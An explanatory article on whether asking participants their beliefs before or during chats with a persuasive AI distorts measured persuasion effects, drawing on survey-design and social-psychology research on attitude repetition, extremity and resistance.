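# Does repeatedly asking people their beliefs distort measures of AI influence?

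## How studies measure whether an AI changed someone's mind

Research on AI persuasion examines whether talking with an AI changes what people believe, on subjects ranging from politics to conspiracy theories and vaccines. The AI is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a typical experiment, volunteers chat online with a model that researchers have instructed to argue for a position, and they rate their agreement with that position on a numerical scale.

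Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they have to ask people about them. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, describe comparing attitudes before and after a conversation as the most common method in published work on persuasion by language models. Some researchers ask after every message. Answering a question about a belief can change the belief or the person's later answers, an effect called reactivity. Where it occurs, the influence that an experiment measures may differ from the influence the same chat would have on someone who was never asked about their beliefs.

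### One participant, three schedules

In an invented example, a participant named Ruth will exchange four rounds of messages with an AI that argues for the proposition "The city should ban private cars from its center." She can rate her agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers still have to choose a measurement schedule, which sets whom they ask, how often and when.

In a post-only design, Ruth chats first and answers once, at the end. Suppose she answers 58. She didn't have to settle on a number or defend one earlier in the session, so no previous answer could have influenced this one. But the researchers don't know where she started, so they can't tell whether she moved from 40 or was at 58 all along.

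To measure whether an AI changed people's minds, researchers randomly assign each participant to talk with the persuasive AI or to have a control conversation, which is a chat with an AI about something unrelated. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence their users' views, a quarter of the participants had a control conversation about travel. The control group also used a chatbot because six of the study's twelve topics concerned interaction between people and chatbots, and using one might teach people something relevant. Having both groups use a chatbot removes that influence from the comparison. The treatment effect is the average answer after the persuasive conversation minus the average answer after the control conversation. If the two averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 points.

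The subtraction makes sense only because random assignment produces groups that are alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured. Researchers can see this balance when they measure attitudes at the start. The experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 people to three groups. Their average starting attitudes were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 out of 100, differences small enough to arise easily by chance.

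Starting attitudes varied far more between individuals than between groups. Their standard deviation was about 25 points, so scores of 25 or 75 were not unusual. This variation is the weakness of the post-only design because it can hide small effects. With 500 people in each of two groups and that much spread in the final answers, the 95 percent margin of error on a treatment effect is about 3 points either way. Researchers would clearly see a 10-point effect but could easily miss one of 2 points.

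A pre-post design accounts for much of that spread. Ruth now rates the car ban twice, at 45 before the chat and 56 after it. Researchers can then statistically remove the part of her final answer that reflects where she started. If people's first and last answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer cuts the margin of error from about 3.1 points to 1.9 with the same thousand participants. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) urged political scientists to ask twice, largely for this reason. By their figures, a post-only study needs around 1,000 respondents for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, while a study with repeated measures needs between 200 and 600, depending on how strongly the two answers correlate.

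In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) questioned 76,977 people before and after their chats. The first answers also let them estimate the effect separately for participants who had initially disagreed with the AI's position, and fill in a value for the few percent who dropped out midway. They still calculated the treatment effect as the difference between the final answers of the treatment and control groups, and used the first answers to make that estimate more precise. They did not treat each person's change from first answer to last as the effect of the AI.

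The third schedule is turn-by-turn elicitation, in which researchers repeat the question during the chat. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ask before the conversation, after each message from the AI and again at the end, which makes six answers in a four-turn chat. Ruth's answers might be 45, 55, 58, 57, 56 and 56. Nearly all her movement follows the first message, and she later drifts back a little. A pre-post design would have recorded only the 45 and the final 56, which would fit a steady climb just as well. The extra answers are useful for finding out which argument worked and whether a longer chat adds anything.

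The control group has to answer on the same schedule, even though its questions then seem unrelated to the conversation. In Moore and colleagues' study, a control participant might discuss whether dogs are better than cats while repeatedly rating the claim that social media are making people stupid.

Under this schedule, Ruth answers five times before giving her last answer. Carryover is the influence of an earlier question or treatment on a later answer, and asking at every turn creates the most opportunities for it. Moore and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own study, writing that repeated questioning can change behavior and may encourage participants to keep their answers stable.

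### What an earlier question can change

An earlier question can shift everyone's answers, whichever conversation they have, and it can also change how far the persuasive conversation moves people. The table below gives invented average agreement scores for four groups of participants, one for each combination of two conversations and two schedules.

| | Control conversation | Persuasive conversation | Treatment effect |
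|---|---|---|---|
| Participants answer only afterwards | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Participants answer before and afterwards | 53 | 61 | 8 |
| Difference the earlier question makes | +3 | +1 | −2 |

In the control column, the earlier question raises agreement by 3 points. No one argued for the car ban in those chats, so the rise comes from asking alone. Perhaps the question got people thinking about traffic, and they warmed to the ban on their own. If it had also raised agreement by 3 points among people in the persuasive conversation, their average would have risen from 60 to 63. The treatment effect would still be 10, because subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels any shift they share.

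In the table, the persuasive group rises by only 1 point, to 61, and the treatment effect falls to 8. Asking the control group the same questions does not correct for this second change. Because both groups answered the same questions at the same times, comparing them correctly measures the conversation's effect on people who have already stated a view, but that effect is smaller than the effect on people who have not.

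Leaving out the control group would produce a different error. Suppose the people who answered twice averaged 50 on their first answer. The persuasive group then rose from 50 to 61, so a researcher who looked only at that group would credit the AI with 11 points, 1 more than its effect of 10 on people who weren't asked beforehand. Subtracting the control group's rise of 3 gives 8, which is 2 too low. The earlier question can therefore make an uncontrolled study overstate an AI's influence and a controlled study understate it.

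Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, study a related design in which each respondent receives both the treatment and the control in turn. They show algebraically that carryover from the first round to the second biases the estimate only if its average differs between people who had the treatment first and people who had the control first. When researchers combine both rounds, the bias is half that difference, so a gap of 4 points would put the estimate off by 2 points, however many people took part. They also suggest that asking questions before any treatment may plausibly have the same average effect in every group, since everyone has the same history of measurement up to that point.

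That is reasonable if a question only nudges people's opinions. It is much less convincing if a question changes how people receive arguments, because only one of the groups goes on to hear arguments for the position. The effect can also shrink without the question making anyone stubborn. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, discuss an experiment in Kenya, unrelated to AI, in which some participants heard a generic campaign speech and others heard one that also raised the issue of land. Asking people beforehand how secure their land rights were might bring land to mind for all of them, including those whose speech never mentioned it. The land speech would then add less, so its measured effect would shrink. The outcome in that experiment was support for the candidate, and the question was about a related matter, but a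 prior question about the outcome itself could work in the same way. The table shows the resulting pattern, in which the control group rises more than the treatment group.

### Notation for the distortion

It helps to have a compact way of writing this down. Let m stand for a measurement schedule. Then tau(m) is the treatment effect under that schedule:

tau(m) = average final answer after the persuasive conversation − average final answer after the control conversation, with both groups on schedule m.

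In the example, tau(post-only) is 10 and tau(pre-post) is 8. The design effect is the change that comes from using one schedule in place of another:

design effect of m = tau(m) − tau(post-only).

The design effect here is 8 − 10 = −2 points. The bottom row of the table gives the same figure, since the earlier question adds 1 point in the persuasive group and 3 points in the control group, and 1 − 3 = −2. A design effect that makes the measured treatment effect smaller, as this one does, is called an attenuation. The 3-point shift in the control group is an example of reactivity, but it is not itself the design effect.

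The post-only design serves as the reference because participants answer its single question after the conversation, too late for the question to affect how they took the arguments. It is an imperfect stand-in for ordinary life because Ruth still knows she is in a study and has to turn what she thinks about cars into a number.

The design effect can be zero even if the earlier question affects people. Blackwell and colleagues point out that the priming bias they study is zero if the question affects no one, if its effects are the same with and without the treatment, or if effects in opposite directions cancel exactly. An average of zero could therefore include some people whom the question made easier to persuade and others whom it made harder to persuade. Researchers cannot tell which people are which, because they cannot observe the same person both with and without the earlier question.

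A loss of one fifth, as in the invented table, is within the range found in real experiments outside AI research. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) compared the two schedules in an experiment where participants read either a favorable or an unfavorable message about genetically modified organisms. In one of its three samples, the treatment effect on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.162 when people answered only afterwards and 0.129 when they also answered before, a reduction of about 20 percent. The reductions in the other two samples were roughly 10 and 14 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from no reduction.

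That uncertainty is typical, because a design effect is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes sampling noise from all four cells. If answers again have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study using only the final answers would need about 4,900 people in each cell, or nearly 20,000 altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a design effect of 2 points. It would also have to randomize the earlier question along with the conversation, as a Solomon four-group design does. Most AI persuasion studies put all their participants on a single schedule, so they can estimate tau(m) for that schedule but not the design effect.

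### A changed belief or a changed report

Even a precise estimate of the design effect doesn't show whether an earlier question changed what people believe or only what they report. Suppose Ruth would have ended at 58 without an earlier question, but ends at 53 after first answering 45. She may really be less convinced, because stating a view led her to read the AI's arguments more critically. The study would then have changed the influence it was meant to measure. Or she may be just as convinced as she would have been otherwise, but remember her 45 and choose a number near it to seem consistent. In that case, the AI had its full influence, but her final rating understates it.

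Both cases count as reactivity, and both produce the same 53 in the data. Jordan and colleagues list three worries that have long made researchers reluctant to ask twice. Respondents may adjust their answers to fit what they think the study is about, which seems to affect only what they report. An early question may draw attention to particular considerations, which could well change the belief itself. Pressure to be consistent could affect either the report or the belief, since a person who gives a number to appear consistent may later come to believe it.

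Asking Ruth whether she meant her answer does not help much, because her reply is another report, subject to the same pressures. Waiting a month helps partly, because she may have forgotten the 45, but much of the persuasion may also have worn off by then. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. A weak effect at that point could mean that the change in belief had faded or that the original answers had overstated it.

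Studies can also measure behavior. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the conversations were about donating real money to Save the Children. A donation is harder to dismiss than a rating on a scale because it costs the person money. But someone who has just told a researcher that the charity deserves support may also donate to be consistent with that statement.

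## How answering a question makes an attitude quicker to recall and more extreme

Laboratory experiments in social psychology, many from the 1980s and 1990s, provide most of what researchers know about how stating an attitude changes it. None of the experiments in this section involved AI. The participants were mostly students who answered questions about the same issues or objects several times in one sitting, usually with nobody trying to persuade them.

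The researchers looked for changes in accessibility and extremity. Accessibility is how quickly an attitude comes to mind, which they usually measured by response time. Extremity is how far an answer lies from the midpoint of the scale in either direction. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings of 30 and 70 are equally extreme because both are 20 points from the middle.

### An attitude as a link in memory

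The psychologist Russell Fazio describes an attitude as a link in memory between an object, such as a politician, a brand of beer or a plan to ban cars, and an evaluation of it. If the link is strong, the evaluation comes to mind as soon as the person meets the object, but if it is weak or missing, the person has to work out an answer on the spot. The first time a researcher asks Ruth about the car ban, she may have to think about her commute, the air and the shops before she settles on 45. The second time, she can recall that answer. In Fazio's account, each time she states her view she practices connecting the ban with her evaluation of it, which strengthens the link.

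In *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, Powell and Fazio (1984) had people state their attitude toward an issue zero, one, three or six times on a survey, then timed their response to another question about it. People responded faster on issues they had already given their attitude on, and the first few answers sped them up more than later ones. If this pattern is general, asking a single question before a conversation already produces much of the increase in recall speed.

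*In What Ways Do Accessible Attitudes Ease Decision Making?* (Barnes and Shavitt, 2023) reports 25 studies with 6,162 participants from a range of cultures. Rehearsing an attitude reliably made people choose faster, but it did not make them report feeling readier to decide. Researchers who rely on people's own descriptions could therefore miss a change that is measurable in response times.

The speedup can also last longer than a typical chat. In *On the Generalization of Attitude Accessibility After Repeated Attitude Expression*, Descheemaeker, Spruyt and colleagues had students judge pictures of beer, water, fruit and vegetables as positive or negative, six times each. A control group sorted the same pictures into solids and liquids. Half an hour later, the students who had judged the pictures as positive or negative were faster at evaluating them, and new ones of the same kinds of things.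 The gap appeared only in the first of three rounds of testing. That round gave the control group practice at evaluating the pictures too, and they had caught up by the second, so measuring accessibility also raises it.

### Answer format and extremity

Repeatedly expressing an attitude might also make it more extreme. Powell and Fazio reported no such effect, but Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, suspected that the earlier study had missed it. Powell and Fazio had tested extremity by comparing different people on the same issues, which is a weaker test than comparing the same person across issues, as they had done for response times. They had also collected every answer on a numerical scale, so people could remember roughly where they had put themselves and choose a similar spot again.

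Downing and colleagues therefore varied the format of the earlier answers. They gave 150 students fifteen issues, including capital punishment, acid rain and the legalization of marijuana. Over two questionnaires, each student answered about some issues once and about others two, four or six times, while three issues did not appear. In the first questionnaire, half the students marked a 9-point scale between two words, such as "harmful" and "beneficial." The other half saw only the two words and circled one. In the second questionnaire, everyone rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support." Finally, a computer timed the students as they pressed yes or no to the words "Good?" and "Bad?" for each issue.

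Repetition sped up answers in both groups. Among students who had used the 9-point scales, average response times fell from 1.28 seconds for issues they had not yet answered questions on to 1.15 seconds for issues they had answered questions on six times. Among students who had circled words, they fell from 1.18 to 1.05 seconds. The decline was fairly even, without the large early drop that Powell and Fazio had found, and it again disappeared in the second round of timing.

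The more often students had circled words for an issue, the more extreme their later ratings of it were, measured as distance from the midpoint (p = .02). Chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 2 percent of the time. Students who had used the 9-point scales showed no such trend. The difference between the two groups is less certain, because a direct test of it gave p = .08.

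Downing and colleagues thought memory most likely explained the difference, though they had no direct evidence for it. A student who had marked 7 out of 9 could remember being mildly in favor and look for a similar place on the longer scale, while one who had circled "good" five times would remember only being in favor, not how strongly.

Another possible reason is that choosing between two words forced students with no opinion to pick a side, while a 9-point scale let them mark the middle. Having picked a side, they may have stuck to it. If so, repetition would have little to do with the extra extremity.

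To check, Downing and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 61 students answered aloud. Each issue appeared on a screen for nine seconds, and the students said in their own words how they felt about it. They were told that they might not feel much either way and could say so. Afterwards they rated the issues on the 29-point scale. The average distance from the midpoint was 7.98 for issues they had not spoken about, 7.78 after one spoken answer, 8.20 after three and 9.08 after five (p = .015 for the trend).

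The total rise of 1.1 points equals about 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Nearly all of it came after the third and fifth answers, and a single answer made no visible difference. The evidence therefore suggests that expressing a view repeatedly makes it more extreme, but gives little reason to expect the same from one question before a chat.

The recordings may help explain the rise. Two judges rated the spoken answers and found that they became slightly more extreme with repetition (p = .06) and less elaborate (p = .08). A student might start by opposing offshore drilling "except where we really need the oil" and end up just opposing it. Remarks such as "as I already said" occasionally revealed to the judges that an answer was a repeat, and Downing and colleagues advised caution about these ratings.

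### Why repetition might push answers outward

Downing and colleagues considered two explanations. In one, people judge how strongly they feel by how easily the answer comes. If "in favor" comes to mind quickly, Ruth may conclude that she must be strongly in favor. This fits the finding that the students whose answers sped up most also tended to become most extreme. But if ease of recall were the cause, repetition should still speed up answers after a statistical adjustment for extremity, and that effect was too weak to detect. The effect of repetition on extremity was also too weak to detect after adjusting for speed, which is what one would expect if both changes had a common source.

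Their other explanation is rehearsal, in which repeating a response ties it, including its wording, more firmly to the object. Students who keep circling "good" are practicing the label at one end of a scale, so they choose a point nearer that end when they later see the full scale. Students who speak in their own words drop qualifications as they repeat themselves, so the response they practice becomes blunter.

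If that is right, the effect shouldn't depend on liking or disliking something. Downing and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, in which they showed 55 students 27 Chinese characters, each in one of nine shades from red through purple to blue. Each character appeared three, five or eight times, and each time the students named its color, either by choosing "red" or "blue" or in their own words. Later they saw the characters in black and rated the remembered colors on a 9-point scale. They gave more extreme ratings to the characters they had seen more often (p = .047), and the format of their earlier answers made no difference to this trend.

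The analogy with attitudes is loose. The students could see the color each time they named it, while Ruth has nothing external to check her opinion of cars against. Downing and colleagues thought the experiment was most relevant to people who have no attitude until someone asks for one and did not claim that the same process explained their first two experiments.

Thinking can have a similar effect without any answers at all. In work by the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues, people who spent some time thinking about an object came to evaluate it more extremely, although they had learned nothing new. Tesser's explanation was that people bring their separate beliefs about the object into line with their overall view. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, illustrates how this could happen with repeated answers, using a model by Charles Judd and Markus Brauer. Someone evaluates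 a brand of watch by adding up its features, each multiplied by the weight it carries in her mind:

inexpensive (0.8 × 1) + trendy (0.6 × 1) + short battery life (0.3 × −1) = 1.10

The next time, her earlier verdict counts as a reason too. Its weight is small, so it adds only 0.2 × 0.8, bringing the total to 1.26. After many repetitions, the verdict has nearly full weight, the good points have gained weight and she no longer considers the battery, so the total is 2.65. The total grows partly because it has an extra term, but the weighted average also rises, from 0.65 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how an opinion could become more extreme without any new information.

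Answering a question takes much less thought than Tesser asked of his participants. Judd, Drake and colleagues (1991), in *Some Dynamic Properties of Attitude Structures*, regard answering as a mild version of his task. An early question might still start control participants thinking about the car ban, which could make their views more extreme in either direction.

Fazio doubted that repetition makes attitudes in general more extreme. According to Norris, he pointed to evidence that it did so only for attitudes that started out neutral, as the fence-sitting explanation predicts. Norris replies that neutral attitudes have the most room to move. On a 9-point scale, someone who starts at 5 can become four points more extreme, while someone who starts at 8 can become only one point more extreme.

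Better evidence against that explanation comes from experiments in which people answered a question about one issue and then about a related one. Judd and colleagues asked 59 students about capital punishment and handgun control, in random order. On a 7-point scale, average ratings of each issue were further from the midpoint when it came second. The distance was 1.83 points rather than 1.28 for handgun control, and 1.93 rather than 1.63 for capital punishment. The students had not been made to choose a side on the second issue and had no earlier rating of it to remember. However, they had also guessed the views of six fictional people on the first issue, so they had done more than answer one question.

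In a follow-up with 105 students, average extremity rose from 1.55 on the first issue to 1.88 on the second when the issues were related, but did not rise when they were unrelated. Women's answers became more extreme on the second issue and men's slightly less so, and the researchers could not explain why. If related questions do affect each other this way, an AI study that first asks Ruth about parking fees might make her rating of the car ban more extreme, even if she has never rated the ban before.

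### A changed judgment or a changed use of the scale

People's ratings may also become more extreme while their attitudes stay the same. Norris points out that someone who moves from 5 to 7 on a scale from "dislike" to "like" may like the thing more, or may only be surer that she likes it. If repetition makes people more confident, and they take the ends of the scale to mean "certain," their ratings will move toward the ends without any change in how much they like the thing.

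Norris tested this with the colored characters, because a judgment of color can be right or wrong. In her first experiment, 611 students judged each character as red or blue three, five or eight times and later rated its color on a 9-point scale. Their ratings were on average 2.37 points from the midpoint after three judgments, 2.46 after five and 2.54 after eight. The true average for the nine shades was 2.22, so the ratings moved further from the truth as repetition increased. Better memory for the colors would have moved them closer to it. Confidence also rose, from 5.90 to 6.45 on a 9-point scale.

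In the second experiment, with 293 students, half rated the remembered colors on the same numerical scale and half picked from a row of the nine actual shades, which is hard to mistake for a question about confidence. On the numerical scale, extremity rose from 2.53 after three judgments to 2.65 after eight. With the row of shades, it barely changed, going from 2.66 to 2.62, although confidence rose in both groups. The difference between the two scales was at the edge of statistical significance (p = .05).

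So the numerical scale probably created some of the extra extremity, but perhaps not all of it. Students who used the patches also remembered the colors as more extreme than they had been, regardless of how often they had judged them. Norris suggests that their memories might already have shifted by the third judgment. But every student had judged each character at least three times, so she could not compare them with people who had judged it once. She concluded that changes in both the students' judgments and their use of the scale probably contribute to the extra extremity.

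### Stating a view in conversation

People also state their views in conversation, without a questionnaire. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, studied this with 140 students in groups of four whose members broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs, and each had 30 seconds to give an opinion on an assigned issue while the partner listened without replying. A fixed schedule had each student speak up to six times about some issues and not at all about others. The schedule also ensured that the number of times students spoke about an issue was nearly unrelated to the number of times they heard about it.

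Each additional time students stated their own view, their final rating became more extreme by 0.09 points on a 29-point scale (p < .02). At that rate, six statements would shift a rating by about 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Hearing other people's opinions more often had no reliable effect, but hearing from more people may have had one (p = .051).

The researchers then let groups of three talk more freely for 16 minutes. Each statement was associated with a rise of 0.29 points, or about 1 point out of 100. This larger figure is harder to interpret because the researchers counted how often people spoke instead of fixing it in advance. Some students may have spoken more because their opinions were already growing stronger.

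The rise also seemed to depend on whether anyone reused a person's arguments. In half the groups, one member had secret instructions to reuse the others' arguments, and the rise was 0.44 points per statement. In the other half, that member avoided doing so, and the rise was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the conditions was uncertain (p < .10), but it became clearer (p < .05) when the researchers left out one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any of the issues. The researchers suspected that people feel validated when someone repeats their argument, and then give that argument more weight.

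A chatbot that paraphrases its user's point before replying may have some of the same effect. But everyone in these groups was on the same side, while a persuasive AI often argues against its user. If it restates Ruth's worry about deliveries to shops and then rebuts it, the restatement might strengthen her worry while the rebuttal weakens it. The group experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

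### Sliders, buttons and chat messages

Applying these results to AI conversations takes some inference, because none of the researchers tested answer formats while an AI was arguing with the participants. Plausibly, numerical sliders keep later answers near earlier ones, while repeated agree/disagree buttons make them more extreme. The students who used 9-point scales seem to have kept roughly the same position even though the labels changed each time and the final scale was much longer. AI persuasion experiments usually repeat their 0–100 rating questions unchanged, which should make an earlier answer at least as easy to reuse.

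The two formats would distort the treatment effect in opposite directions. In the invented study of the car ban, people who answer only afterwards average 50 in the control group and 60 in the persuasive group. If an earlier slider rating led everyone to move their final answer a fifth of the way back toward their first, the treatment effect would fall from 10 points to 8. The first answers average the same in both groups, so they cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, leaving four fifths of the original difference.

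If repeated button presses instead moved every final answer 10 percent further from the midpoint, the control group would stay at 50 and the persuasive group would rise to 61, making the treatment effect 11. The effect would also be 11 if the averages had started at 40 and 50, because the control group would fall to 39 and the persuasive group would stay at 50. Stretching the answers also increases the variation between people, which makes the estimate less precise.

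This arithmetic applies when the final answers become more extreme. If the buttons made people more extreme only before the conversation began, the shift would cancel out when the groups are compared, unless more extreme people respond differently to the AI's arguments.

Researchers can choose between sliders and buttons, but they have less control over what people write in the chat. Even in a post-only design, Ruth may type four messages about why she does or doesn't want cars in the center, stating her view each time. A control participant who chats about travel doesn't get that practice. Some of the measured treatment effect could therefore come from people restating their own opinions, and asking fewer survey questions would not remove that part.

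## Why a belief that has been stated may be harder to move

Two people can both rate the car ban at 45 but differ in how firmly they hold that view. After the same conversation, one might move to 56 and the other only to 47. Resistance is how little an attitude moves when someone argues against it. The second person is more resistant, although neither began with an extreme view. An earlier question could therefore make Ruth harder to persuade even if her first answer remains moderate.

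A control group doesn't correct for added resistance, because its members hear no arguments to resist. Stating a view might make Ruth surer of it, commit her to it, or make her unwilling to look inconsistent to the researcher. The experiments on these possibilities come from psychology, and none involved AI.

### Certainty and importance after repeated answers

If people judge how strongly they feel by how easily an answer comes to mind, they may judge an issue's importance the same way. Roese and Olson (1994), in *Attitude importance as a function of repeated attitude expression*, found that people rated an issue as more important to them after repeatedly stating their attitude toward it.

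Holland, Verplanken and van Knippenberg (2003), in *From repetition to conviction*, had people state their attitudes either once or repeatedly. Those who did so repeatedly became more certain and thought themselves less likely to change their minds, but they did not rate the issues as more important or more central to their values and sense of self. The two experiments therefore gave different results for importance. Holland and colleagues' result is plausible because a quick answer is a reasonable sign that Ruth has settled on a view, while the importance of a car ban depends more on whether she drives to work.

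A person who predicts that she won't change her mind may still change it when she hears a counterargument. *Unpacking attitude certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) came closer to measuring resistance itself. It split certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. Ruth could be quite clear that she is mildly against the ban but have no idea whether she is right. Stating an attitude repeatedly raised clarity, and learning that other people agreed raised correctness. In the last experiment, each kind of certainty separately made people more resistant to an opposing message. So repeatedly stating a view can plausibly make a person more resistant to changing it, even when nobody has given her a new reason to hold it.

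Descheemaeker and colleagues also cite studies in which more accessible attitudes were more resistant to change. Part of this link may exist because people think most about subjects on which they already have good arguments. If so, asking people questions wouldn't reproduce that part.

Holland and colleagues compared giving many answers with giving one. In AI studies, the closest comparison is between asking people their beliefs at every turn and asking them once earlier. The study doesn't show how much certainty the first answer adds.

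### Commitment to a stated position

People may also stick to a position because they have taken it, however sure of it they feel. In a 1955 experiment, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people unanimously give wrong answers. Before hearing those answers, some students wrote down their own judgment and signed it, knowing that the experimenter would collect the sheet. Others wrote it on paper that they would throw away, or on a child's pad that they wiped clean after each line. Students who had written nothing went along with the wrong answers most often. Those who used the pad did so somewhat less often, and those who wrote on paper, whether signed or thrown away, did so far less often.

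The private sheet worked about as well as the signed one, so people do not seem to need an audience to become committed to an answer. The result is therefore relevant to online surveys, which people usually answer alone and anonymously. But the students faced social pressure without being given any arguments, and they were judging something they could see for themselves, whereas Ruth can't check her belief about the car ban against anything on the screen.

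Charles Kiesler, who studied commitment in the 1960s and 1970s, used opinions instead of lines. He and a colleague paid students either one dollar or five to record a speech that they already agreed with, and later exposed them to the opposing case. The students paid one dollar changed their views less. Kiesler argued that a large payment gives people an outside reason for speaking, so speaking commits them less to the view. He thought that committing to a view one already holds mainly makes it harder to change later, without necessarily making it more extreme.

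According to Kiesler, an act binds people more if it is public, important, hard to undo, freely chosen or repeated. Moving a slider in a paid survey has little of most of these qualities. Asking people their beliefs at every turn adds repetition, but they can revise their answer each time, which may teach them that no single answer is final.

The answers people think they gave may affect their later beliefs as much as the answers they actually gave. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people about political issues, secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite side, and showed them the altered answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their views had shifted toward the altered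 answers. The shift was considerably larger among people asked to give reasons for those answers.

Nobody argued with these participants, so the experiment shows how a supposed answer can shift an attitude toward it, and only indirectly how it might keep an attitude from moving. Still, Ruth's situation is close to the condition that produced the larger shift, because she rates the ban at 45 and then gives an AI her reasons over four messages. In a post-only design, she would write the same messages without having a rating to justify.

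More recent evidence counts against part of the older theory. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which 39 laboratories had 4,898 participants write essays either against their own views or on a neutral subject. Arguing against their own views shifted people's attitudes, but it made no significant difference whether the researchers had stressed that writing the essay was a free choice. Under the classic theory, free choice should matter a great deal. The experiment measured attitude change, not resistance, but it is a reason to be careful about Kiesler's list.

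### The wish to look consistent to the researcher

Ruth may also stay near her earlier 45 only to seem consistent, even if the AI has convinced her. This pressure comes from the person reading her answers, whereas commitment binds her to the view itself. If a different researcher asks her later, or if she believes that nobody can connect her two answers, the pressure to seem consistent should weaken but commitment should not.

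A small Dutch experiment suggests how narrow such an effect can be. In *The reactive effect of pretesting in attitude change research* (1980), 203 students took part in a study whose treatment tended to leave people with negative feelings about it. Answering positively worded statements beforehand partly protected students from developing those feelings. The effect was smaller than the already small one found in an earlier experiment, and it appeared only when the questions before and after were identical.

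The effect did not appear on differently worded questions, where some of it should have shown up if the first questionnaire had changed how students experienced the treatment. This suggests that students were matching their earlier answers, perhaps to please the researcher or because they remembered what they had put. Most AI persuasion studies also repeat the same rating questions, which is the condition in which this effect appeared.

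### An attitude as a network of switches

Jonas Dalege, Han van der Maas and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have modeled resistance mathematically. Their Ising attitude model is based on a physics model of magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors. *Psychological Network Models*, a textbook chapter by van der Maas, describes how it works.

Each feeling, belief or behavior concerning the car ban is a node with two positions, +1 if it favors the ban and −1 if it opposes it. For Ruth, "the air would be cleaner" is at +1 and "shops would struggle to get deliveries" is at −1. Links of different strengths connect the nodes, and a positive link pulls two nodes toward the same position. Each node also leans toward one position independently of its links, perhaps because Ruth just enjoys driving. Outside information, such as a campaign or an AI's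 arguments, pushes on all the nodes at once.

The model combines these influences into a quantity called energy:

energy = − sum over nodes of (I + t) × x − sum over linked pairs of W × x × y

Here x and y are the positions of nodes, t is a node's own leaning, I is the outside information and W is the strength of a link. Energy is low when the nodes match their leanings, the information and each other. The probability that Ruth's network is in a given pattern is proportional to exp(−A × energy), where A is how much attention she is paying. At zero attention, every pattern is equally likely. As attention rises, low-energy patterns become far more likely than the others, so the nodes tend to align.

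One of the chapter's simulations has ten nodes, with a link of 0.1 between every pair and no leanings or outside information. The chance that at least nine nodes agree is about 3 percent when attention is 0.1 and 91 percent when it is 2. This is how the model reproduces Tesser's finding about the effect of mere thought.

Resistance follows from the same links. Once the nodes have lined up, an argument that might flip one of them has to overcome the pull of the other nine. A standard simplification replaces each node's neighbors with their average, v, which then has to satisfy:

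v = tanh(A × (I + 0.9 × v))

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and 0.9 is the combined strength of a node's nine links. The table gives v as a rating from 0 to 100 and shows what happens when the information changes from −0.16 (against the ban) to +0.16 (in favor of it).

| Attention | Rating before the arguments | Rating after the arguments | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
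| 0.2 | 48 | 52 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

At an attention of 2, the person stays firmly against the ban even though the information now favors it. As the arguments for the ban got stronger, her rating would rise slowly to about 17, then jump to 99 when the information reached about 0.20. Her rating would fall back only if the information dropped to about −0.20. This dependence on where the network started is called hysteresis, and in this example it appears once attention exceeds about 1.1. The numbers illustrate the model and do not come from measurements of people.

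*Unfreezing attitudes*, a conference abstract from researchers working on the model, applies this to questionnaires. Answering questions draws attention to a subject, so for someone involved in the issue, a questionnaire given before a persuasive message could "freeze" the network and leave the message with little effect. A questionnaire given afterwards could preserve whatever change the message produced.

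Asking Ruth about car bans before the conversation may matter even though the conversation would draw her attention to them anyway. If she answers first, her network lines up around the views she arrived with, and the AI then has to overturn them. If she doesn't, she starts paying attention to the topic as she hears the AI's arguments, and her network may line up on the AI's side.

Under turn-by-turn elicitation, people state their belief after each argument, which could preserve the first gain and block later ones. Nearly all of Ruth's movement would then follow the first message, even if a longer, uninterrupted conversation would have kept persuading her. Follow-up surveys could instead overstate how long persuasion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had all rated their views right after the chat, and if giving those ratings helped the change last, less of it would have remained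 after a month in people who hadn't been questioned.

### Tests of the freezing prediction

*Unfreezing attitudes* proposes an experiment with seven groups. Four form a Solomon four-group design, in which participants either do or do not answer a questionnaire first, and then either do or do not receive a persuasive message. A fifth group answers the first questionnaire well before the message, to test whether the extra attention fades. The last two groups both answer a delayed questionnaire after the message, but only one also answers questions immediately, which would show whether the immediate questions preserve the change.

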